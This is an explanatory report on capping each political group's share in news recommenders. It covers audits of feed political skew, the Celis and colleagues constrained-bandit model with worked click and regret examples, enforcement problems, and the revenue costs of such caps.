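All of these studies treat friendships and followed accounts as the user's choice, which is only partly right because Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups. Messing acknowledges that nobody has measured how those recommendations affect the political make-up of a feed. The 60% that Braghieri and colleagues attribute to friends may therefore be partly due to algorithms.

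### Recommenders on news publishers' own sites

A newspaper's recommender chooses from a smaller stock of articles, all approved by the paper's editors, but political sorting is still possible. In the articles that Braghieri and colleagues scored, 43% of opinion pieces were at least two points from the centre, compared with 2% of other articles. A recommender that learned which columnists a reader liked could therefore easily produce a one-sided opinion section.

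The evidence so far points to small effects of a different kind. In *Algorithmic agenda-setting*, Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg (2024) report an experiment on a Danish tabloid's site during the 2022 general election, comparing 63,721 readers who got personalised recommendations with 16,051 who did not. The personalised group saw softer news and a narrower range of topics, politicians and issues. The differences were statistically significant but small, and some arose indirectly, because readers changed what they read. Einarsson and colleagues warn that even a small effect could matter if it systematically gave certain kinds of politician more exposure.

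Holzleitner and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested a limited form of personalisation at an established news publisher. It made the content more diverse, brought more of the publisher's catalogue into use and reduced the advantage of articles that were already popular. The two results are compatible, since the effect presumably depends on how much of the page is personalised and what the software replaces. A cap on political groups would not affect softer news, just as it would not affect the gossip that worried Pariser.

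### Feeds that lean the same way for everyone

The newest studies cover platforms where people see many posts from accounts they do not follow, so the algorithm has more influence over what appears. Several audits of these platforms have found that feeds tilt in one political direction. If filter bubbles were the main problem there, left-wing and right-wing users would each see mostly posts from their own side.

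In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) set up automated accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia and had each first watch videos from one party. Over 323 runs between April and November 2024, the accounts viewed about 394,000 recommended videos. The skew towards Republican content appeared in all three states, and differences in likes, views or follower numbers did not explain it. It came mainly from videos attacking the other party. Duskin and colleagues likewise found that Twitter's algorithm caused a small shift to the right, whichever side an account followed.

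Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms and Democracy*, report a similar audit of Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. Researchers ran 24 accounts posing as people aged 18 to 24 and classified the political posts by hand. Of the 1,151 posts they could place on the left, right or centre, 58% were right-wing and 26% left-wing. In the last phase, accounts that showed an interest only in left-wing politics still saw 182 right-wing posts, 59 left-wing ones and 43 centrist ones.

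Small audits of this kind vary a lot from run to run. In the first round, 81% of the classified posts on Instagram were right-wing. When the researchers repeated the Finnish part, Instagram showed no right-wing posts. French accounts saw more left-wing than right-wing posts on X, and Romanian feeds contained a lot of centrist government communication. The accounts were also new, with only seven browsing sessions each, while most real users have years of history that the software can learn from.

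A companion survey of 3,063 young adults in the same countries found no overall tilt, with 29% describing their feeds as left-leaning and 25% as right-leaning. But 40% of those strongly on the left said that what they saw matched their views very poorly, compared with 8% of those strongly on the right. If these answers are accurate, many left-wing users have the opposite of a filter bubble.

None of these audits covers AI assistants that select or summarise news, and the results for feeds may not apply to them.

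A cap would also restrict a right-wing feed that a left-wing reader never asked for, but it may not do so often. In the sessions where the European accounts had signalled left-wing interests, 64% of the posts the researchers could classify were right-wing. A feed with this mix would comply with a 75% cap.

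## How does a cap on each political group work, and what personalisation does it leave?

A cap limits the chance that the recommender picks an article from any one content group. Within that limit, the recommender still chooses how much of each group a reader gets and which articles from each group to show. If every article belongs to one of two political sides, a 75% cap means that, on average, at least a quarter of each reader's recommendations come from the side they like less. If some articles count as neutral, the cap no longer guarantees this.

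### The rule

In the model that Celis and colleagues proposed in 2018, the recommender fills one slot at a time. It gives every available article a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and then draws one article at random. The rule limits the total probability of each content group:

ℓᵢ ≤ Σ pₐ(s, t) ≤ uᵢ, where the sum runs over all articles a in group i

Here pₐ(s, t) is the probability that the recommender picks article a at moment t for a reader of type s. The type is whatever the recommender knows about the reader. The floor ℓᵢ and the cap uᵢ are the smallest and largest total probability that group i may have.

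The rule must hold at every moment for every group and every type of reader, so a platform cannot make up for a one-sided month with a balanced one. Celis and Vishnoi contrast this with older fairness rules, which in this setting would restrict only the probabilities the algorithm ends up with, not those it uses while still learning.

In their example, Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles may each have a total probability of at most 75%. There is no separate minimum, but the two shares add up to 100%, so a Republican reader gets at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles. The recommender can still give Republican readers 75% Republican-leaning articles and Democratic readers only 25%.

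Kapoor and colleagues built a news search site with both a floor and a cap. By default, it kept the liberal share between 20% and 80%, and the user's clicks determined where in that range it fell. Users could move both limits with sliders. *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), the peer-reviewed version of the model, also lets the user set the limits, though the mathematics is the same whoever sets them.

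### Two readers and four articles

Suppose a site has two Republican-leaning articles, R1 and R2, and two Democratic-leaning ones, D1 and D2. As with Dana's articles earlier, each stands for a run of similar articles. Reader r is a Republican and reader d is a Democrat. Their chances of clicking are:

| Reader | R1 | R2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| d | 5% | 15% | 45% | 35% |

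Without a cap, the recommender that gets the most clicks shows r only R1 and d only D1. Under a 75% cap, it keeps each reader's favourite for 75% of the slots and fills the rest with the article from the other side that the reader is most likely to click. The table compares these feeds with two stricter alternatives:

| Policy | Reader r's feed | Reader d's feed | Average clicks per 100 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
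| No cap | R1 | D1 | 47.5 |
| 75% cap | 75% R1, 25% D2 | 75% D1, 25% R2 | 40 |
| Half from each side | 50% R1, 50% D2 | 50% D1, 50% R2 | 32.5 |
| One feed for both | Any mix | The same mix | 27.5 |

The last row does not depend on the mix because each of the four articles averages 27.5 clicks per 100 slots across the two readers. Full personalisation adds 20 clicks to that figure, and the capped feeds add 12.5.

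Two kinds of personalisation produce this gain. Personalisation across groups gives r three times as many Republican-leaning articles as d. Personalisation within a group gives r the article R1 and d the article R2, although both are Republican-leaning. If both readers had to get the same article from each side, the best choice would be R1 and D1, which would earn 37.5 clicks per 100 slots at the same 75–25 shares. Choosing articles separately for each reader adds the other 2.5 clicks.

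Reader r sees R1 and D2, while reader d sees D1 and R2, so the capped feeds have no article in common. A cap therefore makes the political mix of two feeds more alike without giving the readers any shared news. The New York Times wants the part of its home page that it does not personalise to provide shared news. The cap also does not affect what kind of Democratic-leaning article r gets, so D2 could be mild or extreme.

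### How many clicks the cap costs

With two content groups, the cost has a simple formula. Let A be the reader's click rate for the best article on their preferred side, and B the rate for the best article on the other side. Without a cap, every slot earns A. With a cap of u, a slot earns uA + (1 − u)B on average. The difference is

A − [uA + (1 − u)B] = (1 − u)(A − B)

For r, this is 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.075, or 7.5 clicks per 100 slots. For d, it is 0.25 × (0.45 − 0.15), which is also 0.075. That accounts for the drop from 47.5 to 40.

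The cap reduces clicks more when the reader's preference is stronger. Maya clicks on 30% of Democratic-leaning articles and 25% of Republican-leaning ones, so the cap would reduce her clicks by only 1.25 per 100 slots. Without it, though, her feed would become as one-sided as r's. The cap therefore reduces clicks least for readers like Maya, whose tastes do least to justify a one-sided feed.

A simulation by Celis and colleagues fits the formula. They used two groups of four articles each and lowered click rates by 10 percentage points on the side the reader disliked. The cap reduced the overall click rate by about a tenth of the floor, as predicted, because 1 − u equals ℓ with two groups. When they held the floor at 25% and varied the difference in click rates between the groups, the reduction was about a quarter of that difference.

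The formula assumes the recommender can show R1 repeatedly. If the feed consists of distinct articles, the cap removes the least appealing ones from the reader's preferred side. In the earlier example with a bell curve of click rates, a recommender that showed Maya the most appealing hundredth of all articles gave her a feed that was 80% Democratic-leaning. A 75% cap would replace about 5% of that feed, swapping articles with click rates of about 51.6% for others at about 51.1%. Maya would lose fewer than one click in 4,000 slots, compared with one in 80 under the formula. The loss remains substantial for a strongly partisan reader, because few articles from the other side come so close to making the feed.

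### How the recommender finds the best feed under a cap

Finding the best feed that obeys the limits is a *linear programming* problem, which means maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. Such problems can be slow to solve when there are many articles. But if every article belongs to exactly one group, a *greedy* method, which takes the best available option at each step, still finds the best feed.

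The recommender ranks the articles by click rate and gives the top one as much probability as the cap allows. It then does the same for each article down the list until the probabilities add up to 100%. For r, R1 gets 75%. R2 is next but gets nothing, because its group has reached the cap. D2 gets the remaining 25%, leaving nothing for D1.

If there are floors, the recommender meets them first, using the best article in each group. With a floor of 25% for each side, it first fills 25% of r's feed with R1 and 25% with D2. The other 50% goes to R1, which brings its group to the 75% cap.

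The best feed never needs more than one article from any group. If it gave some probability to R2, the recommender could get more clicks from r by moving that probability to R1, and the Republican total would stay the same. The caps therefore leave personalisation within each group intact.

Celis and colleagues show that a greedy method also works when one group lies inside another. A platform could, for example, set a floor for left-leaning articles on health care, a subgroup of all left-leaning articles. This might help the "devout and diverse" readers described earlier, who lean left on some topics and right on others. But every floor takes up part of the feed. With 14 topics and two sides, a floor of only 2% for each combination would fix 56% of what everyone sees.

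All of this requires knowing the click rates. A real recommender has to learn them while it obeys the cap.

### How different two readers' feeds can be

If every reader's share of Republican-leaning articles must lie between a floor ℓ and a cap u, no two readers' shares can differ by more than u − ℓ. Celis and colleagues call this difference the *risk difference*, a term from research on discrimination. It runs from 0, when all readers get the same political mix, to 1, when two readers can get articles from entirely different groups.

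With two groups and a 75% cap, each group gets at least 25% of the feed, so the risk difference can be at most 0.5. Readers r and d have this maximum difference, since their Republican shares are 75% and 25%. The gap of 1.0 between Dana's and Rob's capped feeds, on the scale from −1 to +1, is therefore the largest this cap allows.

If the cap equals the floor, the risk difference is zero. In the two-reader example, both readers then get a feed with half from each side, and the recommender can personalise only within each group. Celis and Vishnoi warn that this could cost a platform a lot of revenue.

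Feeds can have a small risk difference and still be unbalanced. If a rule kept every reader's Republican share between 90% and 100%, the risk difference would be at most 0.1, but everyone would get a heavily Republican feed. The audits of TikTok, Instagram and X described earlier suggest that feeds can lean the same way for users on both sides. A regulator who checked only the risk difference could miss such a lean, whereas a cap on each group keeps any group's share from exceeding the limit.

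Other fairness measures give different limits. Legal rulings on discrimination often use an "80% rule", which requires one group's success rate to be at least 80% of another's. Celis and colleagues translate this into a floor of 80/180, or about 44%, on each group's share. With two political sides, the cap would be about 56%, and the average for r and d would fall to about 34 clicks per 100 slots. A 75% cap is much looser, since it lets one side have three times the other's share.

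### Why a neutral group removes the guarantee

The guarantee of 25% from the other side holds only when there are two groups. But one division of content that Celis and colleagues suggest has three: Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning and neutral.

The floor implied by a cap is whatever remains when all the other groups are at their maximum. If there are g groups and each has the same cap u, the other groups can take up to (g − 1)u of the feed. The implied floor is therefore

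max(0, 1 − (g − 1)u)

With two groups and a 75% cap on each, each group gets at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, or 25%. With three groups, 1 − 2 × 0.75 is negative, so the caps don't guarantee any group a minimum share.

Suppose the site adds a neutral article, N1, that both r and d click 30% of the time. Under a 75% cap, the best feed is now 75% R1 and 25% N1 for r, and 75% D1 and 25% N1 for d. Average clicks rise from 40 to about 43 per 100 slots, and neither reader sees anything from the other side.

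Lowering the cap is an awkward remedy. With three groups, a cap guarantees each group a minimum share only if it is below 50%. A 40% cap guarantees each group 20%, but it also applies to neutral articles, so at least 60% of every feed must be partisan, even for a reader who only wants football news. If the rule exempts neutral articles, they can fill any space the cap frees up, and the other groups are no longer guaranteed a share.

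An explicit floor for each political side works better. With a 10% floor, a 75% cap and the neutral article, r's best feed is 75% R1, 15% N1 and 10% D2. It gets 44 clicks per 100 slots, only one fewer than the feed with nothing from the other side. But the football fan's feed must still include 10% from each side.

The cap could also apply only to the political part of the feed. A reader who wants no politics then gets none, while r has to get at least one Democratic-leaning article for every three Republican-leaning ones. But this rule can give the platform a reason to show less politics. In that three-to-one mix, r's political articles get 42.5 clicks per 100 slots. If r clicked on neutral articles 45% of the time, a recommender that maximised clicks would show r no politics, even though R1 is r's favourite article. A real feed would probably not go that far, because readers tire of one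 kind of article.

Neutral content is often the largest group. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) used articles from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, 79% of which mentioned no party or other political entity. A feed with the same proportions would exceed a 75% cap if the cap covered neutral articles. If the cap covered only the political sides, the feed would stay within it even if every political article came from one side. By Nyhan and colleagues' figures, Facebook users in 2020 saw roughly 18 political posts a day, so requiring at least 25% of political posts to come from the other side would guarantee only four or five a day.

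*D-RDW* describes a recommender that sets a target number of articles for each group. In a list of 20 articles, it aims for three that mention only governing parties, three that mention only opposition parties, three that mention both, three that mention independent or foreign parties, and eight that mention none. The targets are the same for every reader, so the recommender personalises only within groups.

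The recommender can also meet a target only if there are enough matching articles. Only 0.88% of the Danish articles mentioned the opposition alone. That is about 39 in the test pool of more than 4,400, but at the same rate a site with 100 fresh articles would have fewer than one on average. When the recommender cannot meet its targets with 20 articles, it makes a shorter list that meets them and fills the remaining slots at random.

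The limits also have to apply after personalisation. In a field experiment on X, Facebook and Reddit, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), one intervention added news posts to users' feeds. The researchers weighted the sources 25% left, 50% moderate and 25% right, then selected the posts most similar to what each user had viewed before, without trying to preserve the political balance. A user with a history of right-wing posts could therefore have received mostly right-wing news from a balanced pool.

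### What one screen can look like

A 75% cap on probability limits one side's average share over many draws, but a single screen can exceed it. If the recommender fills ten slots for r by separate random draws, about one screen in 18 will contain only Republican-leaning articles, and 53% of screens will contain at least eight. Over 1,000 slots, the Republican-leaning share will usually be between 72% and 78%.

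Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* for a related rule that requires similar people to have similar probabilities of getting a treatment. They call the rule *ex ante* because it applies before the random draw, and note that similar people may still get different outcomes.

This makes a cap on probability hard to enforce from outside. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues object that the 2018 model assumes a regulator can control the exact probabilities. An auditor may have only a record of what people saw. Even if a platform obeys the cap exactly, about 15% of readers like r will get 80 or more Republican-leaning articles in their first 100. The auditor would need a much longer record, or many readers, to tell chance from a breach. One of the schemes Borgs and colleagues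 propose instead penalises the platform according to what it actually showed.

The alternative is to limit the number of articles from each group on every screen. In *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022) apply such limits to rankings of people, such as job applicants. Their method keeps every ranking within the limits. It first picks how many places each group gets, with every permitted combination equally likely. It then decides at random which places go to which group, and fills each group's places with its members in order of merit.

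A news site that copied this method would no longer personalise how many articles each reader gets from each group. If the site allowed between three and seven Republican-leaning articles on a screen of ten, both r and d would get five on average. The site could keep these limits but choose the numbers by click rate, giving r seven Republican-leaning articles and d three. It would have to round the 75% cap to 70% or 80%, because ten articles cannot be split 75–25. If the site recommends one article at a time, as in a phone alert, a limit on numbers makes sense only across several alerts.

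A count for the whole screen also leaves the order free, so a platform could obey it and put the other side's articles last every time. With the position bias that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured, three opposing articles in a list of ten would get about 39% of the clicks if they were at the top and 22% if they were at the bottom, assuming the reader liked all ten equally. Unlike the count, the probability rule applies to every slot separately, so with two groups even the first slot on r's screen has at least a 25% chance of holding a Democratic-leaning article. Gorantla and colleagues extend their method to set limits for the top few places as well.

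*A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* found that displayed like counts affected news selection even more than position did, so an opposing article with few likes may get little attention even near the top.

### What readers click on under a cap

As with Dana and Rob, readers' clicks can be more one-sided than their capped feeds. Under the 75% cap, r clicks on Republican-leaning articles in 37.5 of every 100 slots and on Democratic-leaning ones in 5, so 88% of r's clicks are on Republican-leaning articles. For d, 90% of clicks are on Democratic-leaning articles. The Republican-leaning share of the articles they see differs by 50 percentage points between the two readers, and the share of the articles they click on differs by about 78 points.

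Readers also find articles outside the recommended list. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of records from a mobile news app that offered personalised recommendations alongside headlines, topic tabs and other sections. Of 11,440 clicks by users who had a recommendation list that day, only 11.3% were on articles in the list. Headline sections accounted for about 65% of all clicks. The records do not show whether users saw an article in the list before they clicked on it, so the 11.3% may include clicks on articles they found elsewhere.

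The clicks were also less varied than the recommendations. The most common topic made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Much of this gap arose because users received far more recommendations than they clicked on. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for 251 users with enough data, each user's top topic still had a share about seven percentage points higher in clicks. Park measured topics, not political sides, but given where the clicks came from, a political cap on the recommended list alone would directly affect about one click in nine on an app like this one.

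## How does a recommender learn under a cap, and what does the cap cost?

A cap reduces clicks in every slot for as long as it applies. A recommender that starts without knowing its readers' tastes also loses clicks while it learns them, but that loss shrinks over time. In simulations by Celis and colleagues, a moderate cap between two sides reduced clicks only slightly, and the recommender soon got almost as many clicks as the cap allowed. They assumed fixed click rates and measured only clicks, but the typical news publisher now earns more from subscriptions than from advertising.

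### Regret under a cap

Reader r, the Republican in the four-article example, clicks at most 50 times per 100 slots without a cap and 42.5 times under a 75% cap. Suppose a capped recommender starts with no data on r and gets 410 clicks over 1,000 slots. An uncapped recommender with full data on r's tastes from the start would have got 500. The cap accounts for 75 of the 90 missing clicks, and the other 15 were lost while the recommender learned r's tastes.

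Celis and colleagues count only the 15 as regret. They compare the recommender with the best policy that obeys the same limits:

Regret after T slots = Σ (μ · p* − μ · pₜ), summed over slots t = 1 to T

Here μ is the list of true click rates, pₜ is the set of probabilities the recommender uses at slot t, and p* is the best set the limits permit. Each product is an expected number of clicks.

If regret were measured against the best uncapped policy, every recommender that obeyed the cap, even a perfect learner, would always have a regret of at least 7.5 clicks per 100 slots with r. *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) also separates the loss due to learning from the loss due to the rule, which in that paper guarantees each option a minimum share of showings. It defines a regret that takes the guarantees into account, and uses ordinary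 regret to measure the cost of the guarantees.

Their rule keeps the number of times each option is actually shown within a chosen tolerance of its guaranteed share throughout. A revised version of the paper, *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019), contrasts this with the limits on probability that Celis and colleagues use.

### Constrained ε-Greedy

Celis and colleagues propose two algorithms. The simpler one, Constrained ε-Greedy, adapts the ε-greedy method that served Dana's articles earlier. At each slot it does the following:

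1. It works out the average click rate of each article so far.
2. It solves one linear program, which gives the feed that would get the most clicks within the limits if those averages were correct.
3. With probability 1 − ε it draws an article from that feed. With probability ε it draws from a "safe mix", a fixed feed that lies inside the limits and gives every article some chance.
4. It records whether the reader clicked and updates that article's average.

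In their experiments, the researchers set ε to 10/t at slot t, so the first ten slots all came from the safe mix, and by slot 1,000 only one in a hundred did.

Suppose the recommender has filled 99 slots for r and the safe mix gives each of the four articles 25%. At slot 100, ε is 10%:

| Article | Clicks so far | Average | Best feed on these averages | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 27 of 54 | 50% | 75% | 70% |
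| R2 | 4 of 12 | 33% | 0% | 2.5% |
| D1 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| D2 | 1 of 13 | 8% | 0% | 2.5% |

The Republican-leaning articles have a total probability of 72.5%, so the feed obeys the cap while the recommender is still learning. This is true of any such mix, because a weighted average of two permitted feeds is also permitted. Ordinary ε-greedy can break the cap, because it picks articles at random when it explores. On a site where 90% of articles lean Republican, about 90% of those random picks would too.

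The averages in the table rank the Democratic-leaning articles in the wrong order, since r's true click rate is 20% for D2 and 10% for D1. The safe mix can correct this, but slowly, because it would show D2 only about six times over the next 900 slots. Until D2's average passes D1's, the recommender loses only 2.5 clicks per 100 slots, because the mistake affects just the quarter of the feed that goes to the Democratic side.

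Over 1,000 slots, the recommender explores by drawing from the safe mix about 56 times, which loses about seven clicks. The cap loses 75 clicks over the same period.

The algorithm learns separately for each type of reader. A site that treats every reader as a separate type has to start from nothing with each one, while a site that uses a few broad types learns faster but personalises less.

### The slower alternative, L₁-OFUL

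The second algorithm, L₁-OFUL, explores without a safe mix. It adapts OFUL, an existing method that relies on optimism. For each article, the algorithm keeps a range of click rates that the data have not ruled out. It then chooses the permitted feed that would do best if the true rates were as favourable as those ranges allow. An article the reader has rarely seen has a wide range, so its best case is high and the algorithm tries it. As data accumulate, the range narrows and the algorithm stops choosing weak articles.

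The best case is hard to compute. With k articles, the plausible click rates form a region in k dimensions. In the original OFUL this region is an ellipsoid, and finding the best feed over it is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Celis and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid with a diamond-like shape that has 2k corners. The best case must lie at one of those corners, so the algorithm can solve one linear program for each corner and take the highest result. This takes 8 programs per slot for r's four articles and 162 for a site with 81 articles. Constrained ε-Greedy needs one per slot in both cases.

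L₁-OFUL also learns less from each click. If r clicks on R1, Constrained ε-Greedy credits R1, whereas L₁-OFUL credits the whole set of probabilities from which it drew R1 and has to infer each article's appeal from many such sets. It descends from algorithms designed for problems in which nobody can observe which option produced the reward, but a news site can always see which article it showed.

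### How fast the regret grows

Both algorithms have a proven upper bound on regret, which depends on how close the second-best feed is to the best.

Choosing the best feed is a linear program, so the recommender only needs to compare the corners of the set of permitted feeds. Reader r has eight corners under the 75% cap, each giving 75% of the slots to one article from one side and 25% to one article from the other. The best corner is 75% R1 and 25% D2, which gets 42.5 clicks per 100 slots. The second best replaces D2 with D1 and gets 40. The gap between the two, δ, is 0.025 clicks per slot for r.

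For Constrained ε-Greedy, the expected regret after T slots is at most of the order of

log T / (η δ²)

The room η is how much every article's probability in the safe mix could change without breaking a limit. For r it is 12.5 percentage points, because adding that much to both Republican-leaning articles would raise their combined probability from 50% to the 75% cap.

For L₁-OFUL, the regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

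k³ (log T)² / δ

In both cases regret grows with the logarithm of T, or with the square of that logarithm, so the average loss per slot falls towards zero. The cap continues to reduce r's clicks by 7.5 per 100 slots, so in the long run nearly all the clicks r's recommender misses are due to the cap.

Constrained ε-Greedy has the lower ceiling when there are many articles and when T is large. L₁-OFUL's ceiling grows more slowly as the gap narrows, and a cap can narrow the gap. Without a cap, r's best and second-best feeds are R1 alone and R2 alone, with a gap of 0.10. The cap reduces the gap to a quarter of that, which multiplies the ceiling for Constrained ε-Greedy by at least 16. The actual loss is smaller, because picking the wrong feed loses less when the gap is narrower.

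Taken literally, the guarantee is too weak to help a real site. The theorem requires ε to be 4/(ηδ²t), or 1 when that fraction exceeds 1. For r, this keeps the recommender on the safe mix alone for the first 51,200 slots, which is more than six months at the 267 posts a day that the Facebook control group saw in 2020. The proven ceiling on r's regret falls below the total number of clicks at stake only after about 740,000 slots. The researchers set ε to 10/t, which gives far less exploration than the theorem requires, so the evidence for that setting has to come from experiments.

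Strict caps are also easier to learn under than the formula suggests. When exactly half the feed must come from each side, η is zero and the ceiling becomes infinite. But the proof uses η only as a minimum chance of showing each article, and an even mix of r's four articles still shows each one a quarter of the time.

Under the cap, R2 gets almost no exposure once learning is over, although r would click on it 40% of the time. A later method, from *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024), guarantees each group exposure and divides it among the group's articles by merit. Its regret comes from showing the weaker group too often and from misjudging the articles within a group, but the total still grows more slowly than T. In the paper's comparisons, a merit rule alone left some groups with too little exposure, and a simple guarantee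 for groups could produce bias within them.

### Tests with two simulated sides

Celis and colleagues first tested their algorithms on the two groups of four articles described earlier. The click rates were 28%, 46%, 64% and 82% in the preferred group and ten percentage points lower in the other. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 1,000 slots each.

Even over this short period, both algorithms got practically as many clicks as the best capped policy, which is given all the click rates in advance. The cap therefore caused almost all of the loss mentioned earlier, which was about a tenth of the floor, or 2.5 clicks per 100 slots with a floor of 25%.

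Two cruder ways of meeting the same limits did much worse. One, the naive method, meets the floors and then fills the rest of the feed at random. With a 25% floor, it would get about 50 clicks per 100 slots, compared with 79.5 for the best capped policy. Most of the difference comes from showing weak articles, and little from the cap.

The other method runs an ordinary uncapped bandit, uses its choices as far as the cap allows, and fills the remaining slots at random. A platform would do roughly this if it attached a cap to its existing recommender. Once the bandit had settled on the best article, that article would fill 75% of the feed and random articles from the other side would fill the rest, for about 73 clicks per 100 slots. That is nearly seven fewer than the best capped policy gets, because the uncapped bandit can maximise its own clicks without learning which of the other side's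 articles the reader likes. An algorithm that takes the cap into account from the start has to learn this to maximise clicks, since it will always be showing some of those articles.

So how much a platform loses under a cap depends a good deal on how it implements the cap. If a company tried the crude combination and attributed a ten-point loss to the cap, it would be mistaken, because a better implementation could avoid most of that loss.

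### A test on news topics

The next test used real reading records, but its groups were topics, not political parties. The YOW dataset covers 24 people who were paid to read news for four weeks and rate what they read from 0 to 5. Celis and colleagues sorted the articles into seven topics: science, entertainment, business, world, politics, sports and USA. After they removed articles that didn't clearly fit one topic and readers with too few articles, 3,403 articles and 21 readers remained. They simulated a site with 81 articles, the average number of different articles in a day.

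An article's simulated reward depended on its average rating and on how much of the reader's past reading came from its topic. If a reader had never opened a topic, every article on it earned zero. Nineteen of the 21 readers took at least 5% of their articles from science, but only ten took that much from politics and three from sports, so rewards of zero or near zero were common. The researchers call this assumption pessimistic. It may be more pessimistic than it looks, because a personalised recommender had suggested the articles, and some readers may have read little about sports because it seldom offered them any.

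Under moderate caps, both algorithms beat the cruder methods, and with enough time both approached the best capped policy. They lost more reward while learning than in the first test because there were ten times as many articles. Even without caps, the learner fell about 0.05 short of the best possible average reward.

Under the tightest limits, no method did much better than the naive one. If every topic must have exactly one-seventh of the feed, a reader who follows three topics gets four-sevenths of the recommendations from topics that yield no reward. An algorithm cannot improve those slots, because every article it could put there has zero reward. It can only improve its choices within the three topics the reader likes, so it has much less to gain. The best policy under these limits still got at least half the reward of the best unrestricted policy.

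A political cap is unlikely to produce so many zeros, because reader r clicks on 20% of D2 articles and the recommender does better under the cap if it finds D2. The YOW result is a better guide to a rule with many groups, some of which the reader never clicks on.

Constrained ε-Greedy also did better than L₁-OFUL under most of the limits in this test, and it was much faster. With 2,000 steps and a cap of six-sevenths on each topic, it took 3.9 seconds and L₁-OFUL took 187.7.

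Celis and colleagues also found that caps reduced the recommender's performance less than floors when both held readers' feeds to the same maximum difference and the limits were not tight. Suppose a topic's share of the feed may differ by at most six-sevenths between any two readers (a maximum risk difference of six-sevenths). A cap of six-sevenths on every topic achieves this, and the remaining seventh can all go to the reader's second-favourite topic. To get the same result from floors alone, the site would have to give each of the seven topics at least one forty-ninth of the feed, including topics the reader never opens. Caps do better because they let the recommender avoid what the reader likes least, just as they let it fill a capped political feed with neutral articles. In politics, what the reader likes least may be exactly what the rule was supposed to supply. They leave open how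 best to choose among different sets of limits that give the same guarantee.

### Conservative and liberal articles

In their 2019 paper, Celis and colleagues tested the method on a collection of online political news articles that were either conservative or liberal. They found that it could control exposure polarisation, and examined how much revenue a platform loses as that polarisation falls. They also treated the political cap as one case of the wider problem of choosing a varied selection from any catalogue, and tested that version on news and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

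The four-article example gives an idea of the exchange rate between the two goals. With two sides, the largest possible difference between two readers' political mixes is 2u − 1, so both it and the loss of clicks follow directly from the cap u:

| Cap on each side | Largest difference between feeds | Average clicks per 100 slots, r and d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 44.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 40 |
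| 60% | 0.2 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 32.5 |

Each ten-point cut in the cap loses three clicks per 100 slots and brings the feeds 0.2 closer together, so no level is a natural place to stop. The loss is linear only because the example lets the recommender repeat articles. With many distinct articles, as in Maya's case, the first few points cut from the cap would lose fewer clicks than later cuts of the same size.

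Kapoor and colleagues displayed their balanced feed next to an ordinary one so that users could compare them. Users can see the difference in political mix this way, but the display cannot measure how much the feed loses by being balanced.

### What simulated clicks leave out

All these tests simulate clicks using probabilities that the researchers fixed in advance, and the simulated reader never leaves. If r ignores a Democratic-leaning article, the site loses one possible click, but r stays and is just as likely to click on later articles. A real reader might close the app in irritation, and the site would lose any further clicks from that visit. Or the reader might come to like the mixture, and the site would lose fewer clicks.

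The YOW test also kept the same 81 articles available for thousands of steps, although that number came from a single day's news. On a real site, most of them would be gone by the next day. The recommender would have to apply what it had learned about authors, subjects or styles to new articles, and it would never finish learning. The theorems' guarantee of falling regret applies to a fixed list of options.

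Celis and colleagues recognised in 2018 that only a trial with real users could measure how satisfied people are with a more varied feed. A simulation can show that an algorithm finds the best capped feed when its assumptions hold, and it can compare algorithms. But it cannot measure how much a cap reduces clicks in practice, because its estimate depends on the gap in click rates between the two sides, which the researchers assume.

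### Are clicks the right cost?

Equating revenue with clicks suits a site funded by advertising. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) studied a large European newspaper that sells both advertising and subscriptions, and found that content that holds readers' attention may not win subscribers.

A small effect on subscriptions, in either direction, could outweigh the advertising revenue lost through fewer clicks. The newspaper charged about $35 a month and showed about five adverts per page. If each advert earned half a cent, a year's subscription would be worth as much as 16,800 page views. At r's loss of 7.5 clicks per 100 slots, a cap would have to apply to 224,000 slots before the newspaper lost that much advertising revenue.

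Yan and Miller followed 119,913 registered users over 40 weeks in the late 2010s. A language model scored all 62,801 articles the newspaper published in that time from 1 to 5 for "us versus them" language, and separately scored their position on economics, globalisation and the environment. Only 4.8% of the articles scored 4 or 5 for "us versus them" language.

People who click on hostile articles may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for changes in what people read that had outside causes. Their first method used changes in the newsroom's output. If the politics desk happens to publish more hostile articles one week, regular politics readers come across more of them than regular science readers do. The second method used a national election in the middle of the study period, which raised interest in politics much more among readers at home than among readers in a neighbouring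 country with the same language and no election.

With the first method, an extra click on a hostile article raised a reader's time on the site that week by about 11.6% but did not detectably increase subscriptions. With the second method, each extra click during the two election weeks lowered the chance of subscribing that week by about 1.6 percentage points. Existing subscribers also became more likely to cancel. Yan and Miller calculate that the lost subscriptions were worth 59 to 176 times the extra advertising, even at the cautious end of their estimate.

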